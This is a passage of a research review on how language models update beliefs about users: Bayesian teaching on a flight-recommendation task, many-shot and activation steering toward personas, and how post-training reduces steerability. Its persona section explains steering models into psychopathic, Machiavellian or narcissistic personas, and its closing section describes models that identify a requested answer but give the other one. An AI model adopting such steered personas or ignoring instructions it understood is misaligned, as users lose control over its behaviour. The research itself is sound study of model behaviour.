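The two sets of conversations still differ in that the oracle's never contain a user's correction, because the oracle never makes a mistake. A model trained on them will make mistakes in the test and then see corrections, which were absent from its training. The noisy oracle's conversations do contain corrections, but 40% of the answers the model learns from them are wrong, so that experiment can't isolate the effect of training on corrections. A cleaner experiment would keep the mistakes and corrections in the conversations but train the model only on the right answers.

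The teacher's prior matters less than its updating. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on three versions of the Assistant:

- With a uniform prior, which matches the simulated users, the model reached 76%.
- With the prior that Gemma itself had stated, it reached 71%.
- With a prior that reverses Gemma's leanings, it reached 66%.

Even the worst teacher raised the student's accuracy 29 points above the original model's. The disadvantage of the reversed prior grew from 7 points after the first round to 10 after the fifth, although the effect of a wrong prior should fade as choices accumulate. Five rounds may be too few for it to fade, or the student may have learned to update less well from this teacher. The teachers' accuracy would help distinguish between these explanations, but Qiu and colleagues report only the students'.

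A model's stated beliefs and its recommendations also respond differently to training. When Gemma was trained only on the Assistant's best estimate of each user's tastes, choices based on its stated beliefs were 79% accurate, nearly as good as the Assistant's, but its own recommendations were only 55% accurate. Training on both estimates and recommendations brought these figures to 79% and 78%. A developer could therefore train a model to describe its users correctly and still get an assistant that recommends the wrong flights.

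### What Bayesian teaching changes inside the model

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the original Gemma with the two fine-tuned versions. The Bayesian-taught model agreed with the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-taught model and near chance for the original. When the Bayesian-taught model disagreed, it usually leaned toward the Assistant's second choice. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned model, as Bayes' rule requires.

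Probes could read the Assistant's beliefs from the middle and later layers of both fine-tuned models, more accurately after Bayesian teaching. To test whether the models' recommendations depend on these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the beliefs by averaging the internal activity from 500 conversations in which the user strongly preferred, say, low prices, and blending it into the activity of another conversation across eight layers. If the recommendations do depend on the beliefs, they should then change exactly when the Assistant's would. A model that never changes its answer would score about 50% on this measure. The Bayesian-taught model scored 77% and the oracle-taught one 52%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

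They then calculated the best flight exactly from the beliefs decoded by the probes. This raised agreement with the Assistant by only 2 points for the Bayesian-taught model, to 86%, but by 9 points for the oracle-taught one, to 78%. The Bayesian-taught model's remaining errors therefore come mainly from imperfect beliefs, while the oracle-taught model also fails to make full use of the beliefs it has.

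Transplanting beliefs from the Bayesian-taught model into the oracle-taught model raised the latter's score on the same measure from 52% to 61%. The reverse transplant lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 77% to 61%. Better beliefs helped but didn't close the gap, so Bayesian teaching must also have changed how the model uses its beliefs. The interventions worked only when they covered many words and several layers at once, so the beliefs are spread widely through the network. This makes it harder to say exactly how the model updates them.

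### Hotels, shopping and people who make mistakes

To test whether the fine-tuning was useful beyond flights, Qiu and colleagues tried the flight-trained models on hotels, described by distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities, and on real products from a simulated web shop.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Original | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
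| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The shopping results are stronger evidence of transfer than the hotel results, because the hotel task has the same mathematical structure as the flight task. In the shopping task, the options are product descriptions, and nobody can list everything a shopper might want. Training directly on shopping still worked better than training on flights, with accuracies of 81% to 84%. For Qwen, Bayesian teaching's small lead over oracle teaching wasn't statistically significant. The flight-trained models also worked when flights had two to eight features, although they were trained on four.

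Real users are also inconsistent. In another test, simulated users sometimes picked a flight other than their favourite. When they did so in 10% to 60% of choices, the Bayesian-taught Gemma was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant it had learned from. With the 500 human participants, the Bayesian-taught models also did better than the Assistant.

Qiu and colleagues see this as an advantage of language models over symbolic programs. But the Assistant's problem comes from its assumption that users never make mistakes, which means one slip can permanently rule out the user's true tastes. A programmer could change that assumption. Suppose that in the small example the Assistant allowed for a 10% chance of a mistake, split evenly between the two wrong flights. After the choice of B, each of the three matching users would have a probability of 31%, and each of the other five would keep 1.7%,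 enough to recover if later choices matched them. A fair comparison would give the Assistant this allowance and a prior that fits real travellers. The student's advantage over this particular teacher is still useful, since developers seldom know how often their users make mistakes.

Human participants were much harder to predict than simulated users. Their choices matched their own ratings only 60% of the time, despite instructions to choose consistently. Some of this is surely carelessness. The rest may come from the formula, which can't represent somebody who takes the shortest flight under $400 and ignores everything else. Across all these participants, Bayesian teaching beat the original models in only some model families. Learning from choices helps most when the choices are reliable and the user is unusual. The Bayesian-taught Gemma's lead over the original was larger among participants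 who chose consistently in at least four of the five rounds, about 40% of the data.

### Old models and newer evidence

The open models in the flight task date from 2024, and the most recent model, GPT-4.1 Mini, appeared in 2025. None of them was trained to reason at length before answering, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help models that were. Later work on the task has mostly kept the old models. For example, Tsvilodub and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in October 2026.

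In *AdaptFuse*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same three models but left their weights unchanged and kept the posterior in a separate program. They reached 76.2% accuracy with Gemma, 76.3% with Llama and 67.3% with Qwen, two to three points above their own runs of Bayesian teaching. The advantage nearly disappears when compared with the accuracies Qiu and colleagues report for Bayesian teaching. The main benefit of AdaptFuse is that it needs no fine-tuning and no training on users' data.

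Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, moved to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with an eight-feature version of the task in which the model may ask questions. Their method has the model estimate how much an answer would improve its recommendation,

$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,\max_a \text{EU}(a\mid y)-\max_a \text{EU}(a),$$

where EU is the expected value of recommending flight $a$, before or after the answer $y$ to question $q$. The model asks only if this gain exceeds the cost of bothering the user. Across flights, shopping and guessing games, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The calculation depends on the model's own beliefs about the user, so a model that doesn't learn from five rounds of choices would also misjudge which questions are worth asking.

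The closest evidence on reasoning models comes from a different game, in which players collect evidence over several rounds before choosing an answer. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), all eight set-ups with extended reasoning became more accurate with more evidence, by 40 percentage points on average. Of the set-ups without written reasoning, only GPT-4.1 Mini improved clearly. It gained just two points over five rounds of flights, so success in the game doesn't guarantee success with flights. Still, a model can do the flight task's calculation in writing, by eliminating the users who don't fit and then adding up the scores. Given the results with reasoning and code in artificial problems, current models would probably do far better than 37%.

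Keeping track of a real person over a long period is harder. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on users whose preferences change, with five possible answers to each question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When the models were wrong, they picked the user's outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing a wrong answer at random. This excess of four points is real but small, so most of the errors must have causes other than relying on old preferences. Reasoning made little difference among OpenAI's models.

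More capable models may also have firmer defaults. *PriceBench* (2026) had 28 models choose between bookings and found that the more capable ones chose more consistently by price and quality, while weaker ones often picked by position in the list or almost at random. A default based on price and quality would suit most travellers from the first booking, but it would suit somebody who wants the slow, expensive flight only if the model gave it up after a few choices. Repeating the flight task on these models, with the 30-round version and the test that supplies the correct posterior, would show whether they do.

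## Persona examples and activation steering

Measuring how long a model keeps its default is easier when each question has only two possible answers. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 examples of an assistant answering as a particular persona would. They fitted a formula for how the model's next answer changes with the number of examples.

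The questions come from an existing collection, with 1,000 for each persona. Each is a yes-or-no question about whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of them, so a model can't match the persona by agreeing with everything. Post-trained models seldom adopt five of the personas by default. Three of these represent psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two are kinds of nihilist. Another set, which includes personas interested in science or music, is closer to the default. Most of the work used the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, with checks on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B.

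The assistant gives the persona's answer in every example, which is evidence about how the user wants it to behave. The model can presumably already predict how a persona such as a nihilist would answer, so it mainly has to infer whether to answer that way.

### Adding a direction to the model's state

As a transformer processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, leaving the prompt and the weights unchanged. To build this list, Bigelow and colleagues ran the model on questions followed by the persona's answer and on the same questions followed by the opposite answer. They averaged the activations at one layer for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction $d$. They then steered the model by adding $m\,d$ at the same layer, where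 the strength $m$ can be positive or negative. In each model, steering worked best at one layer and had no clear effect at most layers.

Suppose that the model's log odds of adopting the persona depend on its activations $v$ through a simple weighted sum, $w\cdot v$, plus a constant. Steering changes the sum to

$$w\cdot(v+m\,d)=w\cdot v+m\,(w\cdot d).$$

The added term, $a\,m$, doesn't depend on $v$, so it is the same for every prompt. Changing the prior odds would also add a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret steering as a change of prior.

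### The formula and the crossover

By Bayes' rule, the log posterior odds are the log prior odds plus the evidence. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. Earlier measurements on long prompts suggested that later examples count for less, with the benefit falling as a power of their position. If the $n$th example contributes $k\,n^{-\alpha}$, with α between 0 and 1, the total is approximately

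$$\int_0^N k\,n^{-\alpha}\,dn=\frac{k}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}=g\,N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The complete model is then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{default}\mid\text{examples})}=a\,m+b+g\,N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the log prior odds, $g$ sets the strength of the evidence, and α is the discount on later examples. With $g=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the first example adds 1 to the log odds and the sixteenth adds only 0.13. Bayes' rule doesn't require this discount, although a reasoner who thinks that the examples largely repeat each other should apply one.

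With this discount, the total evidence keeps growing, though ever more slowly, and eventually outweighs any finite prior. The forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found with coin flips instead limits the total evidence.

The model switches when the log odds reach zero. If it starts out favouring the default, this happens at

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{g}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $b=-4$, $g=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and no steering, the switch comes at $4^2=16$ examples. A steering shift of +2 reduces the evidence needed from 4 to 2, so the switch comes at $2^2=4$ examples. A shift of −2 raises it to 6, which delays the switch to $6^2=36$ examples. The table gives the probability of the persona's answer with the same $g$ and $\alpha$.

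| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior log odds −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Prior log odds −4, steering shift +2 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Prior log odds −8 | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |

### Why a strong prior gives way suddenly

A small change in log odds changes a probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely, but only 0.018 when the persona's answer has a probability of 1.8%. Even quickly accumulating evidence therefore has little effect on the probability at first.

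In the last row of the table, 16 examples raise the log odds from −8 to −4, halfway to the switch. The probability rises only from 0.03% to 1.8%, so someone who watched the model's answers would probably conclude that the examples had no effect. Another 48 examples bring the probability to 50%, and 36 more bring it to 88%.

The weaker prior in the first row gives a much steadier rise of two to three percentage points per example up to the sixteenth. The rise looks sudden only on a graph with a logarithmic axis for the number of examples. But if a model always gives its more likely answer, even this gradual change in belief appears as an abrupt switch at $N^*$.

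A tester who wants to predict steerability should therefore track log odds rather than count answers. This requires access to the model's probabilities, because at 0.03% the persona's answer would appear only about once in 3,000 samples. Users don't have this access, so someone who gives ten examples and sees no change can't tell whether the model is close to switching or will never switch.

The predicted crossover is also sensitive to small errors in $\alpha$. In the first row, the switch would come at 10 examples if $\alpha$ were 0.4 instead of 0.5, and at 32 if it were 0.6. The strength of the prior also has a large effect. With $\alpha=0.5$, doubling the log prior odds from −4 to −8 quadruples the number of examples needed.

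### How well the formula fits

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues tested 29 steering strengths with 25 different example counts. For each combination, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sets of examples. They modelled the resulting 725 averages with a formula that has four fitted parameters, $a$, $b$, $g$ and α. They repeatedly held out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the held-out results.

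For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the held-out results across the five unlikely personas. Predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. The other small models gave similar results, except that Qwen's correlation for crossover points was 0.91. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also had a correlation of 0.98, but it began to match a persona after just a few examples, far fewer than the smaller models needed.

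The formula also worked on a task without personas, in which the labels for sentences from financial news (positive, neutral and negative) had swapped meanings. The steering direction ran between the usual meanings and the new ones, and the correlation was 0.96. The model adopted the new meanings, but it needed many more examples than it did for the personas. Some earlier flipped-label tests may therefore have stopped too soon, since a discounted curve can look like a plateau if the prompt is short.

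The correlation fell to 0.87 for the personas that were already likely, perhaps partly because their probabilities had little room to rise, which left less variation to predict. These personas' curves also tended to rise more sharply or level off earlier.

These correlations show that the formula can predict behavior at steering strengths left out of the fit. Bigelow and colleagues never held out the longest prompts or a whole persona, so the results don't show that a tester could try five examples and predict what happens after fifty.

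### Bayesian scaling laws

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did test that kind of prediction, without steering. Suppose that examples come from one task with prior probability $\rho_+$, and that all other tasks together have prior probability $\rho_-$. An example has probability $P_+$ under the right task and $P_-$ under the others, and $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. After $n$ examples, the expected probability of the next one is

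$$\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn}}.$$

This is an average of $P_+$ and $P_-$, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the tasks. The log posterior odds behind those weights are

$$\log\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}+n\,K\log\frac{P_+}{P_-},$$

which is the formula for personas with no steering and no discount. The discount changes how much a weaker prior helps. If log prior odds of −4 take 16 undiscounted examples to overcome, a shift of +2 reduces the number to 8, compared with 4 when $\alpha=0.5$.

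Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on GINC, the artificial text from Xie and colleagues' experiments, with five equally common sources, so the true prior was known. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. This result is the best evidence that a prior fitted to such a curve can reflect the training data.

They then fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. The table shows the typical error as a share of the average probability.

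| Formula | Error on the remaining 95% |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | 4.9% |
| Power law | 6.2% |
| Logistic curve | 8.1% |
| Bounded power law | 11.4% |
| Bayesian, with more free parameters | 18.2% |

The Bayesian form made the best predictions only when Arora and colleagues limited its free parameters. The version with more free parameters fitted complete curves slightly better but made the worst predictions.

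This advantage mostly disappeared on seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. When fitted to whole curves, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 16.3% and the logistic curve 16.0%. Most differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

The same caution applies to the persona experiments, where other S-shaped curves might also fit the effect of examples. The more distinctive prediction is that steering adds the same amount to the log odds however many examples the model has seen. If steering instead worked like four extra examples, then with $g=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$ it would add 2 to the log odds of a model that had seen no examples but only 0.47 after 16. The good fit across both steering and examples favours a constant shift, though directly comparing the two formulas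 would give stronger evidence.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of persona questions. The post-trained version had lower fitted priors for these personas, but both versions' fitted posteriors eventually approached certainty. So post-training seems to have changed $b$ without removing the model's ability to learn the personas from examples.

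### Limits of the steering term

The steering term works only in a limited range. For Llama-3.1-8B, that was roughly −3 to 3 for the three personality traits and −1.5 to 1.5 for the nihilist personas. Under very strong steering, the model's answers approached 50%, even with many examples in the prompt, whereas the formula predicts that they would approach certainty. Steering had no clear effect in another small model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the personas nonlinearly or not at all, or that their method may not have found the right direction.

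*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives a partial explanation by analysing a simplified language model in which each concept is a group of words. Stronger steering raises the total probability of the target group along an S-shaped curve, but the probabilities of most individual words peak and then fall. The strongest steering leaves only a few words with any probability, which damages the text. Experiments on eleven language models supported the analysis. In the simplified model, the best strength depends on the prompt, so no single $m$ is ideal for every user.

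A tester can't easily predict the coefficient $a$ either. Bigelow and colleagues derive that it depends on the length of the direction $d$, so a larger difference between the two groups of activations should give stronger steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested a similar idea on 50 behaviours and found that the size of the difference explained only 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked. That study scored written answers instead of log odds, but its result is still a good reason to measure $a$ for each behaviour.

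### What the averages hide

The four numbers describe an average over 100 prompts, and individual prompts may behave quite differently. If half of the prompts switched abruptly at 8 examples and the other half at 32, the average would rise in two steps. If the switches were spread more evenly, the average would rise smoothly even though each prompt still switched abruptly. Bigelow and colleagues say that their formula fits averages better than raw results.

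The effect of steering varies a great deal between prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used the same method on 36 sets of two-answer questions about a model's behaviour and personality. They measured how far steering shifted the log odds between the two answers, which equal the difference between the scores that Llama-2-7B gives them. The average shift was in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions it was in the opposite direction, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. If steering only changed the prior, the shift would be the same for every question. Steering was more reliable when the individual pairs of activations differed in a consistent direction.

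This was an older model, and its prompts didn't vary the number of examples, so the figure may not apply to the persona experiments. Even if it does, predictions for one user's prompt could still be poor, because the 0.98 correlation is for averages.

The formula also allows only two possibilities, the persona or the default. The label task had three answers but still only two rules. Real preferences overlap, and changing one expectation can change others. In a follow-up, *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate their emotions after every sentence. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. How close the emotions were in a map of the model's ratings partly predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.65. The researchers didn't fit a similar formula for the number of sentences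 because the amount of evidence varies enormously from one text to the next, as it does in ordinary conversations with users.

### Is the intercept a prior?

The curve's intercept, $b$, is the log odds of the persona's answer with no examples and no steering. It is a prior in the sense that it describes the model's answers before any evidence, but it is not necessarily a belief about users. A model may answer "yes" to a question about enjoying science because it usually answers that way, whether or not it predicts that this user wants a science enthusiast. Training can also make a persona unlikely for reasons unrelated to how many users want it.

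So a low $b$ alone doesn't mean that the model over-shrinks. If one user in 55 wanted the persona, log prior odds of −4 would be correct. The evidence term might still be too weak. Suppose an assistant with the persona would give the answer in each example 95% of the time, and an ordinary assistant 5% of the time. Each example would then add 2.94 to the log odds, and two independent examples would overcome the prior. A model that needed 16 would be giving the examples too little weight. The formula separates these two causes of slow updating, because the answer without examples gives $b$ and the later answers give $g$ and α.

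If $b$ is more than a fitted number, it should be predictable from something other than the curve. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a different task. Llama-3.1-8B read sequences of words produced by random steps around a hidden network of 16 words and had to predict a neighbouring word. The network was either a ring with 16 links or a grid with 24. The researchers assumed that $b$ falls as the number of bits needed to list the links rises, and the grid did have the lower $b$. This fits the idea that models expect simple structures. But the test compared only two networks, and a straight line fits any two intercepts perfectly, so only the direction of the difference was a real prediction.

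A prior should also respond correctly to evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with coin flips in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They distinguish the content of a belief, such as a 60% chance of heads, from its weight, which is the number of new flips it counts for.

Li and colleagues changed the activations only at the end of the earlier flips, then showed the model new flips. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the change remained after 16 new flips, compared with 42% of the effect of a real record. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were at most 24% and 43%. A neutral passage of the same length didn't remove the change, so the new flips must have. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with a different design, kept 40% of the change when the researchers applied it at 16 positions, more than the 29% it kept from a real record. In the two smaller models, then, steering changed the answer but didn't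 make it as resistant to new evidence as a real record does.

Steering that stays on throughout the prompt, as in the persona experiments, instead adds a constant to the log odds that new evidence doesn't remove. For yes-or-no personas, this is equivalent to changing the prior, which also adds a constant to the log odds. For preferences that vary in strength, it would be a lasting bias. In the normal model of a traveller's taste, moving the prior mean by 1 moves the estimate by $B$, which shrinks toward zero as choices accumulate, whereas constant steering would shift the estimate by the same amount even after a thousand bookings.

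The form of the evidence also affects its weight. Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same 64 coin flips either as a full list or as totals of heads and tails. Both forms carry the same information about the coin, so each should have counted as much as 64 new flips. Across models and two ways of asking, the list counted as much as 20 to 53 new flips and the totals as much as 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote out the totals and added the new flips. Both forms then counted as much as 58 to 67 new flips.

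Many assistants store a short summary of what they have learned about a user instead of the original conversations. A note that a traveller took the slower flight in 9 of 12 bookings might lead to the same recommendation as the 12 bookings would, but later evidence could be much more or much less likely to change that recommendation if the assistant has only the note.

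## Post-training and the loss of steerability

Most of the models in the flight and persona experiments had already been post-trained, so those experiments can't show which stage of training made the models' defaults hard to change. The few comparisons with base models gave mixed results. In Si and colleagues' tests, the base version of GPT-3 was easier to move away from its preferred rule than a post-trained version, but the base version of Gemma 2 9B recommended flights as badly as the post-trained version. Two later studies address the question directly. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared base and post-trained versions of the same models on a large collection of tasks. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, post-trained models themselves and measured them during the process.

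### Drawing out an ability and overriding a prior

Examples in a prompt can serve two purposes. When a user gives a model three English sentences with French translations, the model already knows how to translate, and the examples only indicate the task. Sorensen and colleagues call this capability elicitation. When a user provides three of her own emails and wants a fourth in the same style, the model can't know the style in advance, so it has to allow for many styles and use the emails to narrow them down. Sorensen and colleagues call this in-context steerability. A confident prior helps with translation, where much the same answer is right for everybody, but makes it harder to match the style of the user's emails.

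The researchers assembled Spectrum Suite, a set of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, to measure steerability. Many tasks involve predicting a person's answers, for instance on a survey, from that person's earlier ones. Others involve writing more texts of a given kind or predicting further draws from an unknown distribution of numbers. Every task has a description followed by a series of examples. The researchers recorded the probability a model gave each new output after seeing the description and the earlier examples.

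In steerability tests of the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was significantly lower after post-training in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly higher in only 7. Two of those seven were tests of predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. On eight tests of general ability, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, so post-training doesn't make models worse at using examples in general. An unsuitable prompt probably doesn't explain the lower steerability either, because each post-trained model was given the best of three prompt formats.

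Some of the falls in accuracy were small. On the World Values Survey, where the models predicted a respondent's answers from up to 21 earlier ones, post-training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. The figures are also averages over prompts with different numbers of examples. A poor starting guess and updating too slowly would both lower the average, so these results can't separate the two faults. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create priors too strong for examples to override, but leave testing this to later work.

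### Overconfidence about flights

Post-training had a much larger effect on the models' confidence. Spectrum Suite includes the flight task, and the table shows its results averaged over up to nine examples. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives its answers and how often those answers are right.

| Flight task | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
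| Gemma 3 12B, loss | 1.32 | 4.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B, accuracy | 41.2% | 40.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, calibration error | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3 14B, loss | 1.29 | 2.92 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 14B, accuracy | 43.7% | 40.8% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, loss | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 42.0% | 40.2% | 33.4% |

Accuracy depends only on which flight the model ranks first, while log loss also reflects how sure the model was, because it depends on the probability the model gave the flight the user chose. Suppose a model picks the right one of three flights 40.6% of the time, as the post-trained Gemma does. If it always gave its pick a probability of 40.6% and split the rest evenly, its loss would be 1.09. If it always gave its pick 99.8%, its loss would be about 4.1. Gemma's confidence surely varied, but a loss of 4.06 means that it often gave the user's choice almost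 no probability.

An assistant this sure of itself would hardly ever ask the user a question, even though it is wrong 59% of the time.

Still, a model can be overconfident without having a prior that is hard to override. If post-training multiplied all of a model's log odds by four, an 84% probability that the traveller is loyal to an airline would become 99.9%, but the ranking of the possible answers would stay the same. A developer could undo this by dividing the log odds by four, but no such rescaling can restore lost accuracy. The 35 significant falls in accuracy are therefore better evidence of lost steerability than the more striking increases in loss.

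Llama's loss on flights barely changed. Across all tasks with a fixed set of answers, post-training raised the loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, but in only 11 of 25 for Llama. How much overconfidence post-training causes probably depends on the recipe.

Written answers also become more alike after post-training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from both the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, then grouped those with similar wording. The base version's answers fell into an average of 9.3 groups per question, and the post-trained version's into 3.6. Some of this narrowing is welcome, because the questions came from a test of truthfulness and many possible answers to them are false.

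### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy starts from the base model and trains it on part of Spectrum Suite. It works as follows:

1. A program picks a task and collects examples from a single source, such as one person.
2. It shuffles the examples and puts the task's description in front of them, except in a fifth of cases, where it leaves the description out.
3. The model predicts each output in turn from everything before it.
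4. Training adjusts the weights to lower the log loss on the outputs alone. If there is no description, the first output doesn't count.
5. The program goes through the data only once, which limits memorisation.

Before the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability as widely as real answers vary. It learns a prior this way, and it learns from the later outputs how far to move from that prior. Shuffling the examples removes any information in their order, which encourages the exchangeability that Falck and colleagues often found missing. Small transformers trained in much the same way gave nearly Bayesian answers, but here the tasks are real people.

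On tasks from new sources, the tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Their accuracy was better in 3, worse in 2 and not significantly different in 10. The method therefore mainly improves calibration while keeping the base model's steerability. It also restores variety. Given only a description, the tuned Gemma produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts, while the post-trained version produced about 6.

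On the flight task, the models tuned with Spectrum Tuning had losses between 1.08 and 1.12, close to the 1.10 that a model would get by giving each of the three flights the same probability. Llama's accuracy fell to chance. Spectrum Tuning stopped the models from being overconfident about what travellers want, but didn't teach them to infer it. Bayesian teaching had done so by training on flights directly.

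Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to models that were already post-trained, and the average multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08, compared with 1.00 for the standard method and 1.19 for untouched base models. This suggests that post-training hadn't destroyed the ability to adapt. In another check, they replaced the training data with ordinary ability tasks in the same layout, and the multiple-choice loss was 1.03, the same as with an equally small sample of Spectrum Suite. The layout may therefore matter more for steerability than the subject matter, although the Spectrum Suite data did better at matching the spread of people's answers.

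The system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), which used Spectrum Tuning, won a competition to predict how individual annotators would label texts. But leaving out Spectrum Tuning made its predictions significantly worse on only one of the four data sets, where the error rate rose from 28.9% to 30.3%. The predictions became significantly worse on all four when the model was given one example from each annotator instead of roughly 16 to 35.

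### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Released base and post-trained models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. Dierking and colleagues instead trained models toward one side of a disagreement and kept everything else the same. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible answers each, organised around Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the two answers reflect opposite attitudes to uncertainty. Other dimensions contrast individual choice with loyalty to a group, or deference to leaders with equal standing. They trained one copy of the model toward each pole of each dimension, twelve runs in all. They set aside for testing every question about work or family, plus a third of the rest.

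Dierking and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can narrow. In default collapse, it nearly always expresses one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. In steerability loss, it becomes less able to adopt another perspective when told to. A model can have the first without the second. For instance, it might suggest recipes with meat by default but switch as soon as the user mentions being vegan. They measured defaults with neutral prompts and steerability with prompts that firmly instructed the model to adopt one of two opposing perspectives. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for each perspective.

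The first method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a chosen answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the twelve runs. The last column comes from a later experiment.

| Held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
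| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers follow the instruction (1 to 7, 4 is neutral) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 training steps, about a tenth of the way through the first pass over the data. The effects were about as strong on work and family, topics left out of the training, so the model had learned to favour a value in general and not just particular answers. The training included no instructions to take a side, so the model was never trained to disobey them.

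The other two methods use preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. In both methods, a number β controls how far the model can move from its starting point, and a larger β lets it move further.

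After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely onto one behavior at every β tested. Steerability stayed above 80% at the lowest β, 0.5, but fell below 25% at the highest, 20. So a model can have a firm default and still be easy to steer if β is low enough.

The RLHF results for Llama are less consistent. The share of questions on which the model chose the trained side by default rose from 52% at a β of 5 to 69% at 20 and 92% at 1,000. Steerability also fell faster with a larger β in multiple-choice tests, but in written answers it ended lower at a β of 10 (4.3 on the seven-point scale) than at 1,000 (5.4). At a β of 10, the model also gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, so the multiple-choice results at that setting are based on a small part of the model's output distribution. Dierking and colleagues ran each setting only once. Overall, their results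 clearly show that one-sided training reduces steerability, but how the reduction varies with β is less certain.

### Can't or won't

A model that doesn't follow an instruction may be unable to identify which answer fits the requested perspective, or it may identify that answer but give the other one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To distinguish them, they gave the model a description of one pole with the same question and its two answers, and asked which answer matched the description. A question counted as recognised only if the model was right for both poles. If the model recognised both answers but failed to follow at least one of the two instructions, they classed the failure as "won't".

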